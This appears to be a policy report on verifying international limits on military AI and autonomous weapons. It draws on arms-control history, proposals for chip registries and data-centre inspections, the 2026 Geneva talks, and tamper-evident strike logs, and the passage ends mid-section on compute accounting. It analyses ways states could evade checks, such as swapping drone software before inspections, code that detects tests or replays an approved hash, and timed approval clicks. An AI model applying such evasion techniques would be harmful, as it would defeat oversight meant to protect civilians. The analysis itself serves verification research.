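- An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, codenamed Curveball, said he had worked on mobile germ-weapon laboratories. The United States presented his story to the Security Council, although American officers had had almost no direct contact with him. When UN inspectors went to a site he had described, they found a wall across the route that he said the trucks used. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.
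- Hussein Kamel told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. American officials went on citing his defection as evidence of Iraqi deception but left out this part, which turned out to be largely right.

Curveball's account was not obviously less plausible than Pasechnik's. Experts visited the places Pasechnik had named in 1991, and what they saw fitted his account. The visit to Curveball's site contradicted him, but the governments that relied on him continued as before.

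### Whistleblowers and interviews under an AI agreement

Two recent papers propose using human sources to check agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three of its six layers of verification (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) depend mainly on people. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 people, and those for Google DeepMind's Gemini list 1,254.

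Under their plan, a state would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured. All visits would be the same length, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Employees could read their employer's declarations on a computer there and then tell the verifier if something was wrong. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but unable to see the screen. The two sides would agree in advance on what the verifier may ask, to protect unrelated secrets. Rewards could depend on independent confirmation, to discourage invented stories.

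*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research and ranks whistleblowers first for finding covert projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This would address a real fear, but a person in danger can't wait for inspectors to confirm the story, and the promise would also attract fabricators like Curveball.

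The strongest objection is that a repressive state can punish sources. Hussein Kamel returned to Iraq in 1996 after assurances of a pardon and was killed within days. Uniform visits make it harder to identify a whistleblower, but a government could threaten everyone who attends, or their relatives. It could also staff the secret work with a small, loyal group and never send them to the visits. Baker and colleagues suggest using publications and other public sources to check whether the right people have attended, but accept that enough loyalty and compartmentalisation might defeat this system.

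Interviews have the same weakness. By 7 March 2003, Blix's team had asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. A refusal might have come from someone hiding a weapon or from someone afraid of the police. Scher suggests a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. In a repressive state, the researcher would then be interviewed in front of the officials they fear.

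Better lie detection might make interviews more useful, but governments could also use it on dissidents. Baker and colleagues therefore decline to recommend developing it, while Scher lists it as an option. He warns more generally that some of his mechanisms could be used for political repression.

Domestic overseers can usually offer sources more protection. American service members, for example, have a legal right to contact Congress or an inspector general. They still cannot lawfully give classified details to anyone without the right clearance, so a whistleblower in a waived special access programme could share those details with very few legislators.

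### Where software differs

Biological and nuclear programmes leave physical traces. Anthrax drifted over Sverdlovsk, and a swab can pick up uranium particles years after the work has stopped. Software that lets a drone attack without a command leaves no physical trace, and a technician can replace it before an inspector arrives. If the software malfunctions and the drone kills the wrong people, the military can blame an operator.

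Software projects also need far fewer people. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the Soviet programme employed an average of 30,000 people over the 17 years from 1972 to 1989. That would be one defector like Pasechnik in about 510,000 person-years. At that rate, the 20 engineers who rewrote a drone's software in the earlier example would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing a defector in five years. Even if they were a hundred times as willing to talk, the chance would be about 2%.

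The people who use the software are a more promising source. If 5,000 drone operators knew that their weapons could attack without a command, and had the same hundredfold willingness to report it, at least one would almost certainly do so within five years. Human sources may therefore be most useful for limits on use, where other evidence is weakest. A force could reduce the risk of exposure by keeping the function switched off, and telling nobody outside the engineering team, until a war began.

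A software defector could also bring better evidence than Pasechnik did. Pasechnik could only describe a weapons laboratory, but an engineer could copy the drone's code onto a memory card. Foreign specialists could then run the code to see whether it attacks without a command. They would still have to find out whether the force had installed it on any drones.

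## Inspecting military sites: missile treaties, chemical weapons and AI proposals

In July 1988, the Soviet Union let American inspectors move in beside one of its missile factories while still hiding its biological weapons. Rivals have since opened other military sites to each other, under rules that specified exactly what inspectors could look at. Researchers now propose similar inspections of the data centres where states train and run AI.

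### Missile factories and sealed canisters

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, was especially hard to police because the factory at Votkinsk that had assembled it was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted longer-range missile. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars.

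The negotiators therefore agreed to put inspectors at the gate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 Americans could live at Votkinsk for up to 13 years and watch the plant day and night. They could patrol the perimeter and weigh, measure and scan any railcar large enough to hold an SS-20, but they could not enter the plant. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and look inside its opened canister. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a factory in Utah that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile until 1987. The United States was making nothing that resembled an SS-20, but it accepted the inspectors for reciprocity.

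The railcar scanner at Votkinsk arrived late because it was complicated and the two sides had to agree on every detail of its use. According to The Moscow Times (2015), Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty used the delay to argue that nobody could verify peace, although the other inspections were going well. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument if it depended on unfinished hardware.

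American negotiators also worried about missiles already in the field. The Soviet Union was turning some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the solution. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons, which a detector could pick up through the canister.

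In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each kind, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. On later visits, a missile passed if its readings were within 50% of the benchmark. If they differed by more, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, whatever the detector showed.

This procedure revealed the number of warheads without revealing their design. It also kept false alarms from becoming diplomatic crises, because opening the lid could settle an odd reading. Checks on AI will need a similarly quick way to settle suspicious results, even if nobody finds a measurement as simple as a neutron count.

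Both sides used their full quota of 60 short-notice inspections in the first three years. The treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001, but its ban on the missiles continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* recounts that the United States later accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile and gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019.

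### New START and its suspension

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It also capped missiles, bombers and launchers. Within 45 days the two governments declared what they had, then updated the figures every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Between updates they notified each other of changes, for example when a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours.

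Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year to test these declarations. In one type, inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them (Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*). Inspectors could also use neutron detectors to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as the host claimed. By 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications (Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*).

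Inspections stopped that year because of the pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of breaching the treaty, and in February President Putin suspended Russia's participation, demanding that Washington end its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending any data or notifications on 28 February, according to the State Department (2025). The United States responded with countermeasures.

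Satellite images could still show the number of missile silos and bombers, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The warhead limit therefore became much harder to check, although New START formally remained in force. The treaty expired in February 2026, and later that month an American official said he knew of no informal agreement to keep observing its limits (RFE/RL's *New START*).

Regular inspections gave each government detailed knowledge of the other's forces, but that knowledge went out of date after the inspections ended. Knowledge of military AI would go out of date much faster, because a force can change its software many times in the six months between New START's data updates.

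### The chemical weapons inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors routinely visit declared sites, including ordinary chemical plants. The OPCW planned 200 of these inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, including 130 a year at plants that make common industrial chemicals.

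Members can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member state, including a military base. The accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection it considers abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

Few armed forces would accept such a right without protection for secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention provides this through *managed access*, which lets the host limit what inspectors see as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer their question another way. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and restrict sample tests to banned chemicals and their traces. If a site has 50 buildings, the host may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number at random instead of entering them all.

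Managed access also lets a host log off its computers. This hardly matters when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but it would hide most of what they need to see to check limits on military AI. The host can also keep the team out of the buildings for up to 108 hours after it arrives in the country, although inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. In that time the host could easily replace a drone's software, although it would struggle to remove traces of nerve agent.

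By 2020, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, and none appears to have done so since. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the idea "uncharted territory". After a chemical attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the OPCW investigated with a fact-finding mission rather than a challenge inspection.

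States have several reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser has to make its suspicion formal and may have to reveal intelligence to justify it. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. The accused state may also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own bases. Accusing a state with a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia, also carries political risks. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is no good way to measure how much.

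### A visit to a military computing site

The most detailed proposals for inspecting AI sites come from researchers who want to limit the training of powerful general-purpose models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) mention limits on autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for an agreement. They also assume that governments worldwide would want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The inspection methods they propose could still work at a military data centre if a treaty covered it.

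Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspection would start with a state declaring every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Within 120 days, the state would submit a register of each cluster's location, its chips' types and serial numbers, and how the chips were connected. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, so that inspectors could watch. Broken chips would stay on the register until someone certified their destruction. Otherwise, a base could write off 500 working chips as scrap and install them somewhere else.

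Inspectors would then count the chips and check a random sample against the register. By the IAEA's formula, checking only 46 of the 10,000 entries would give a 90% chance of noticing if 500 chips were missing. If 50 were missing, inspectors would need to check 451 entries for the same chance.

A matching serial number is weak evidence, because a state could put the same number on a different chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each chip a secret cryptographic key that it could use to prove its identity. H100s already have such a key, but it's unclear how well it would withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. Inspectors could also put seals on the chips or their packaging, which wouldn't stop anyone from opening a server but would show if someone had.

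Between visits, cameras would monitor the chips and could show whether technicians had swapped them or changed the cables between them. Joint monitoring at the gates would check whatever entered or left. This gate monitoring is close to what the inspectors did at Votkinsk, although a chip is much easier to smuggle past a gate than a missile.

Inspectors could look for hidden chips by comparing the site's power use with what the declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the 10,000 on this base would need about 13. Another 1,000 chips behind a false wall would add 10%, which inspectors might well notice. A hidden cupboard with 100 chips would add only 1%, which normal variation could easily mask. Chips of different ages, or ordinary computers in the same building, make the comparison harder. Inspectors would also have to look for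 private generators, measure the building against its floor plan and trace the power cables and cooling pipes to their ends.

Interviews can help inspectors find computer halls missing from a site's plans. A technician who maintains the cooling system may know about such a hall without knowing what its computers do. Inspectors could ask several people separately how many halls they service and compare the answers with the plans, although staff who fear punishment may all give the same false answer.

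The host could shield its classified work by turning off screens, covering labels that name military units and escorting the visitors along an agreed route. Russia and the United States similarly covered warheads while leaving them countable. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from the site of a monitored training run. With these protections, inspectors could establish that 10,000 chips are present without learning what the chips compute. Checking the computations requires other methods.

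In future, chips might report their location, which would reduce the need for visits. Servers at known locations would send each chip a signal and estimate its distance from the delay in its reply. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions of this method were at least two years away. A year later, the draft treaty's commentary reported no significant progress. A military force could not use the method on chips it keeps disconnected from outside networks, as many forces would for secret work.

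### How many sites inspectors would have to visit

Even a good inspection reveals nothing about the sites that inspectors skip. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state has declared 20 military computing sites, that two of them are breaking the rules and that inspectors visit five at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the two is

1 − (15/20 × 14/19) ≈ 45%.

The first fraction is the chance that one violating site escapes a visit, and the second is the chance that the other escapes too. Inspectors would need to visit 14 of the 20 sites to have a more than 90% chance of reaching at least one violating site.

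Inspectors might also visit the right site and miss the violation. If they recognise a violation only half the time, the chance of catching the state with five visits falls from 45% to about 24%. Four years of such visits would raise it to 66% if each visit had an independent chance of success. But inspectors who missed a well-hidden room on their first visit may well miss it again.

Intelligence would improve the odds more than a few extra visits would. If satellite images or an informant narrowed the search to eight sites that included both violators, five visits would reach at least one of them 89% of the time. But the inspected state would want to know why inspectors kept choosing those eight sites, and the answer could expose the informant. Mixing in some random visits would help protect the source but leave fewer visits for suspect sites.

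### Who would send the inspectors?

Under the draft treaty, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would have the power to approve challenge inspections. The council generally needs the agreement of all its members to act. If that rule applied to challenge inspections, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The chemical weapons rules avoid this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless a large majority stops it.

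Researchers at Uppsala University and their co-authors propose inspections that would not require an accusation. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, followed a research meeting in April 2026 and draws on data about 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. They found that states inspected each other in 95% of the arrangements from two-party treaties, while nearly half the arrangements from treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution. They conclude that a global AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, separate from the IAEA and modelled partly on the OPCW.

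Under the plan, the inspectorate would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. An unusual pattern would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This addresses the problem that Syria illustrates and could make inspections seem more routine.

Setting the trigger would be difficult. If the system ran one test a week at each of 20 sites, with a 1% false alarm rate, a fully compliant state would face about ten unnecessary inspections a year. Governments would argue over how sensitive to make the trigger, much as they argued over how many test-ban inspections to allow. An automatic trigger would also work only where the inspectorate had data, and states would be least willing to provide data from military sites.

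Staffing an AI inspectorate could be just as hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years. If an AI inspectorate had the same rule, people who knew its methods and other states' secrets would regularly leave and look for other jobs.

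In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme. For example, nuclear plants must give the agency an itemised list of their nuclear material. The AI equivalent would be a confidential inventory of the chips, servers, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no organisation has the power to demand it. Her most promising candidate is a shared database of public information, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. Researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

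Scher and Thiergart rate a chip registry as highly feasible within a year, but they assume that governments already want an agreement. Krawec counts the missing institution as an obstacle, so the ratings conflict less than they seem to. Compiling a list of chips is technically easy, so the main problem is getting armed forces to hand it over.

### The military's objections

Armed forces would object that inspections give an enemy targeting data, although the largest data centres are already visible to satellites. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their nuclear forces, but both also had missile submarines that could retaliate if those sites were destroyed. A state that gathered most of its military computing in a few declared buildings might have no such reserve. The draft treaty's commentary describes this vulnerability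 as an advantage, because others could more easily disable concentrated chips if a state kept violating the agreement. Site plans that showed only the computer halls, and not the air defences, would reduce the danger but not remove it.

Espionage is a broader worry because, as Daley points out, monitors could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. Covers and escorts reduce part of this risk. To guard against bugged equipment, inspectors could bring two identical cameras and let the host choose one to take apart before they install the other. Daley also wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. He cites research that reduced such leaks, but only in six narrow verification tasks.

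The third objection comes mainly from industry, since armed forces use privately owned data centres whose layout and cooling may be valuable trade secrets. Daley notes that disputes over commercial confidentiality helped cause the talks on biological weapons inspections to fail. Chemical companies, however, have accepted OPCW visits for almost three decades. An AI inspectorate could similarly keep companies' inventories confidential and restrict where its inspectors may work after they leave, though that restriction would make it even harder to recruit them.

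### Limits a visit cannot test

Site visits work best for limits on numbers. An inspector can count the drones in a hangar about as reliably as the warheads on a missile, if the state has declared the hangar. For limits on computing, an inspector can confirm how many chips a site has, and therefore the most computing they could do, but not whether the state spent the past month using them to forecast the weather or to train a targeting model.

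Counting weapons is not enough to verify limits on their functions, because a banned feature may exist only in software. Inspectors checking drones, for example, would have to test them or examine their code.

Limits on how AI is used are even harder to verify. Inspectors at a command post might see a trained officer at every screen, a written rule that requires approval for each strike and a working button to cancel an attack. They could not tell from any of this how long those officers will spend on each target in wartime, when the software is proposing hundreds a day.

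## Checking whether a weapon can attack without a human decision

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. In 2026 they agreed on what new rules might contain but left open whether they would be binding. The draft rules rely on each state to check its own compliance, and an outside inspector would struggle to tell whether a drone needs an operator's decision before it attacks.

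### What the Geneva talks agreed

An expert group under the convention adopted a set of "elements" for a future agreement on 4 September 2026. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to a machine-generated UN transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record hours before the adoption that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. A drone that can attack by itself therefore counts even if its operators normally choose every target.

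The chair's explanation also suggests that the description may not cover a drone sent against one tank formation that officers have identified, but does cover a drone told to look for tanks. The drone and its code could be identical in both cases.

The elements do not ban all such weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. The December draft lists ways to provide that control and judgement, such as limiting the target types, area, duration and number of attacks. To prove a violation of rules like these, a verifier would have to show both that a drone chose its own target and that the people who launched it could not foresee or limit what it would do.

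The convention's Review Conference, which ended on 21 November, had to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a rulebook, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 members of the convention. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

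The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The major military powers also stated different aims. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. The United States preferred national guidelines and sought more flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

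### Each state checks itself

The December draft does not provide for inspections, declarations to other governments or a body to judge compliance. It asks states to review the legality of their own weapons, and to do so again after any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets. States must also have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. They may choose to share their review practices with each other, taking national security into account.

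The adopted elements probably don't add outside checks. When the chair presented them to the convention's members a week later, he listed the description of the weapons, the applicable law, human judgement, ways to reduce risk, and accountability, but did not mention verification. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

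In the last days of bargaining, negotiators also removed wording that a verification system could have built on. An earlier draft called for these weapons to be traceable, which would have given inspectors a reason to ask for logs. Peru defended the traceability wording at the UN talks on 3 September, but the final text drops it, along with explainability, predictability and reliability. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

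A paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or stockpile weapons that cannot be used lawfully was also dropped. The chair explained in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. If the paragraph stays out, inspectors will have no forbidden weapons to look for in factories and depots in peacetime.

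The expert group could still add verification by 2028, but the Review Conference was a bad sign. Procedural disputes prevented it from even reviewing how states were implementing the existing convention.

### One drone with two modes

A small attack drone might have a camera, a radio link and a chip that recognises vehicles. In operator mode, the drone sends back its video with a box drawn around each vehicle. The operator selects a vehicle, and the software steers the drone into it. In autonomous mode, a rule such as "attack the first object that is at least 90% likely to be a tank" replaces the operator's choice.

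A weapon can use the same airframe, camera, chip, warhead and recognition software whether or not a human makes the decision to attack. The difference could be one setting. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine already have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. Software that follows a target someone has chosen does less than software that finds its own, but both need a camera and a processor on board.

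Suppose inspectors examine 300 of these drones on Monday and find that every one waits for an operator. If a technician adds the autonomous mode on Tuesday, that finding no longer holds. A good check therefore has to establish what the drone can do when it is inspected and then show that nobody has changed it since, or else provide evidence from each attack of whether a human made the decision.

### A sealed record of each attack

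In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for a campaign group of scientists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a tamper-evident record of every attack, including what the operator saw and the command the operator gave. The state would send a treaty organisation a cryptographic hash of each record and produce the record itself only if the organisation asked about that attack.

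A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in one widely used standard. Changing a single pixel of a video produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string, or to recover the file from it. A modern version of the scheme could work like this:

1. The control station saves the video, the operator's commands and their times in one file, and adds a long random number.
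2. It computes the file's hash and sends this to the treaty organisation, which records when it arrived.
3. If someone later questions the attack, the state shows the organisation's inspectors the file and the random number.
4. The inspectors compute the hash again. If it matches, the file is the one the state committed to at the time.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing what a record says. Without it, if a record could say only "approved" or "not approved", a rival could hash both versions and see which one matched.

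Sending a hash after each attack would still reveal how often a force was attacking. Instead, the force could combine the day's hashes in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and so on until one hash was left to send. To prove later that a particular record was among 1,000 from that day, it would need to show that record and ten other hashes, which would reveal nothing about the contents of the other 999. It could add dummy records to disguise the total. But then it could also file several versions of the same attack and later produce the most flattering one, unless each attack had a single-use serial number.

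The hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the state filed it, but not that the record was true to begin with. A program at the control station could issue the "operator's" command, and the resulting file would still pass the hash check. Video of the operator would make the record harder to fake, but a state could stage the video too, and convincing artificial video has become much easier to make since 2013.

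Attacks that the state never records are a bigger problem. If journalists or the victims report a strike for which no hash exists, the gap is strong evidence against the state, but the gap goes unnoticed if nobody outside learns of the strike. Jamming can also create gaps in an honest state's records, because when a drone destroys itself out of radio contact, the control station has only the data it received before the link failed.

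No government appears to have publicly tested the scheme on a weapon. Recent technical work has focused on tamper-evident records for data centres, like those Harack and colleagues propose. A control station is smaller and easier to seal than a data centre, but it may be in a tent near the front, and its owner will want to change it often.

### Inspecting the part that fires

Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification*, published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2021, proposes a different approach. Inspectors determine whether a system contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI can command. They can do this without reading all the software by concentrating on the functions that AI must not control and checking whether any AI can reach them.

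On the drone, that would mean examining the small controller that arms the warhead. Its designers could make it accept only commands digitally signed with a key in the operator's console. Inspectors would check the controller's code and wiring, but would not need to examine the recognition software or the radar data. This would suit managed access, and it might avoid Türkiye's objection to sharing source code if states agreed to open only this component to inspectors.

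The lock works only if a person controls the key. A force could copy the key onto the drone, or let a program in the console sign every target the software proposes. It could also store uninspected controllers and install them when war began.

Mittelsteadt also suggests looking at hardware, because some AI needs specialised chips and a system without them probably cannot run it. This might work well for nuclear launch equipment, but it is a poor test for drones, because ordinary processors can run simple recognition software and a drone may need a better chip to navigate. A rule against attacking people, which the Red Cross wants (ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)), would also be awkward to check, because software that recognises people to avoid them could also help a drone attack them.

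To detect changes between visits, inspectors could seal the controller or measure the faint electromagnetic signals it gives off, which vary with the program it is running. But an autonomous mode that is switched off would give off no signal of its own. Inspectors could also ask each drone to report a hash of its installed software and compare this with the approved version. A dishonest program could store and repeat the approved hash, so the answer would have to come from a separate chip that the host could not reprogram. Even then, forces at war change drone software constantly to cope with new jamming, and every honest update would alter the hash and need another review.

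A live test avoids some of these problems. Inspectors could fly a randomly chosen drone towards dummy vehicles, cut its link to the operator and see whether it attacks. An attack would show that the drone has the capability, but turning back would be less informative, because the software may have detected the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, cutting their emissions when their software detected laboratory conditions. A drone could similarly keep its autonomous mode locked unless it was over enemy territory.

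The July 2026 draft of the Geneva elements called for states to run similar tests themselves, in realistic and varied conditions, according to the ICRC. If a state agreed to show the results, inspectors could ask what the drone did each time it lost contact. Months of tests on how well drones choose targets alone could suggest that the force plans to let them attack without a human decision.

### Limits visible from outside

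Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre take a more practical approach in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They consider intrusive inspections, limits on physical characteristics that an observer can see, and rules on how systems behave. For example, a treaty could set a maximum payload or range for small armed drones, whether a person or software chooses their targets. Inspectors could then check compliance by weighing and measuring the drones.

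The main advantage of such a rule is that it still works after software updates. But it restricts piloted drones as much as autonomous ones, and armies that have come to depend on cheap piloted drones are unlikely to give them up. It also doesn't prevent a permitted drone from attacking without a human decision. A cap on payload might reduce the harm from autonomous weapons, but it would not verify that a promise of human control is being kept.

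Limits on behaviour work best where autonomy is easy to see and dangerous to both sides. Two navies could agree that no uncrewed ship will come within five kilometres of the other's crewed ships. Each could check this by radar, without knowing whether a person or software was steering. Such a rule would help little on a crowded battlefield, where thousands of drones attack at close range and each side wants its own to do so.

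### What the battlefield shows

War gives investigators evidence that peacetime inspectors lack, because each side can capture the other's drones, jam them and record what they do. Most of this evidence shows what a drone can do, and much less of it shows whether a person chose a particular target.

| Finding | What it suggests | How a person could still have chosen the target |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage contains recognition software | The drone could probably find targets itself | An operator used the software only as an aid |
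| Wreckage has no radio receiver or cable | Nobody could stop the attack after launch | Someone entered the target before launch |
| The drone attacks after jamming cuts its link | It can finish an attack alone | An operator had already selected the target |
| It hits a vehicle that arrived after the link failed | The software very probably chose the vehicle | The drone had a second link that jamming did not affect |
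| A small unit attacks 200 targets in five minutes | People had little time for each target | Other operators were helping from elsewhere |

The time at which a drone lost its link can help separate these explanations. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If jamming begins at that point and the drone still hits its target, an operator may well have chosen the target first. If the drone has been out of contact for ten minutes, it has flown almost 17 kilometres, and an operator could hardly have selected a moving vehicle that far ahead. But investigators would need to know when the link failed, and the army doing the jamming is seldom a neutral source for that information.

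Wreckage is hard to examine because the explosion may destroy the drone's memory, and the owner can encrypt the software or make the drone erase it. An unexploded drone is far more useful, because specialists can run its code on simulated images and see what it attacks. They would then know what that drone could do, but they would still need its log, if it kept one, to know which mode its operators had used.

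A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it described as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones chose any target on their own, though headlines presented the case as perhaps the first time a machine had hunted people by itself. The manufacturer said that an operator makes the decision to attack. Outsiders still do not know whether the forces used the drones in an autonomous mode or under an operator's control.

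Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflicts, according to Alabama Public Radio. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, and semi-autonomous drones carried out some of the strikes, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. Casualty records like these rarely establish whether a person chose the target.

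### Deciding and approving

Even a complete and accurate log may not show whether a person was in control, because it records the same click whether an officer decided on an attack or only approved whatever the software proposed. Deciding means having the time, information and authority to reach a different answer from the software's.

Governments in Geneva disagree about how much human control is required, and when. In 2025 the chair of the talks asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). In 2026 Israel told the experts that people might exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it, according to a transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bangladesh warned against human involvement that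 is merely remote or procedural. Singapore pointed out that air defences may have only seconds to react, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully.

Suppose a log shows that an officer instructed a drone to make up to six attacks on armoured vehicles within an area of 16 square kilometres over two hours. The drone then attacked six vehicles without further approval. On Israel's account, the officer may have exercised judgement before the launch. Bangladesh might say that nobody judged the circumstances of the six attacks. More data from the drone would not settle the disagreement, because the two governments would apply different standards to the same facts.

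If an agreement required a human decision on each target, a log could record each click, the time spent on it, whether the officer opened the original image, and how often they rejected a target. In the example of 200 targets in five minutes, ten officers working without a break would have 15 seconds for each target. That may be enough to confirm a warship on open water, but it is surely too little to work out who is inside a house.

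None of these measures is conclusive. An officer who approves 500 proposals out of 500 may be careless, or the software may be very good. A force that knows inspectors will time approvals can program the software not to accept a click for the first half minute.

A better test would be to plant mistakes in the software's proposals and count how many the officers reject. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays they are checking. During an exercise, inspectors could add 20 false targets, such as ambulances marked as missile launchers. If attentive officers reject 90% of them and inattentive ones reject 10%, the attentive officers would catch about 18 and the inattentive ones about two. Few armies would let a foreign inspector watch, since the results would also reveal how to fool their officers, but a country's own inspector general could run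 the test.

An exercise cannot reproduce the pressure of war. Officers who know that inspectors are testing them will check each target more carefully, but they may approve almost everything when they are tired and under fire. To learn how officers behave in combat, inspectors would have to plant false targets, such as an ambulance, during real operations, with a safeguard that cancelled any attack on them. A commander could reasonably refuse, because a fault in the safeguard could kill the people in the ambulance.

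## Accounting for the computing done in declared data centres

An inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre knows the most computing they could have done, but not what they were used for. In compute accounting, the owner declares every job the chips ran, and a verifier checks whether those jobs are real and whether they account for nearly all of that maximum. If both are true, too little computing is left over for a large secret job.

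The method builds on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring the computing that developers use to train large models. Baker and colleagues have since worked out many of the details and extended it to cover running models as well as training them. They published their plan as a working paper, before peer review.

### From sealed record to final tally

The scheme has four steps:

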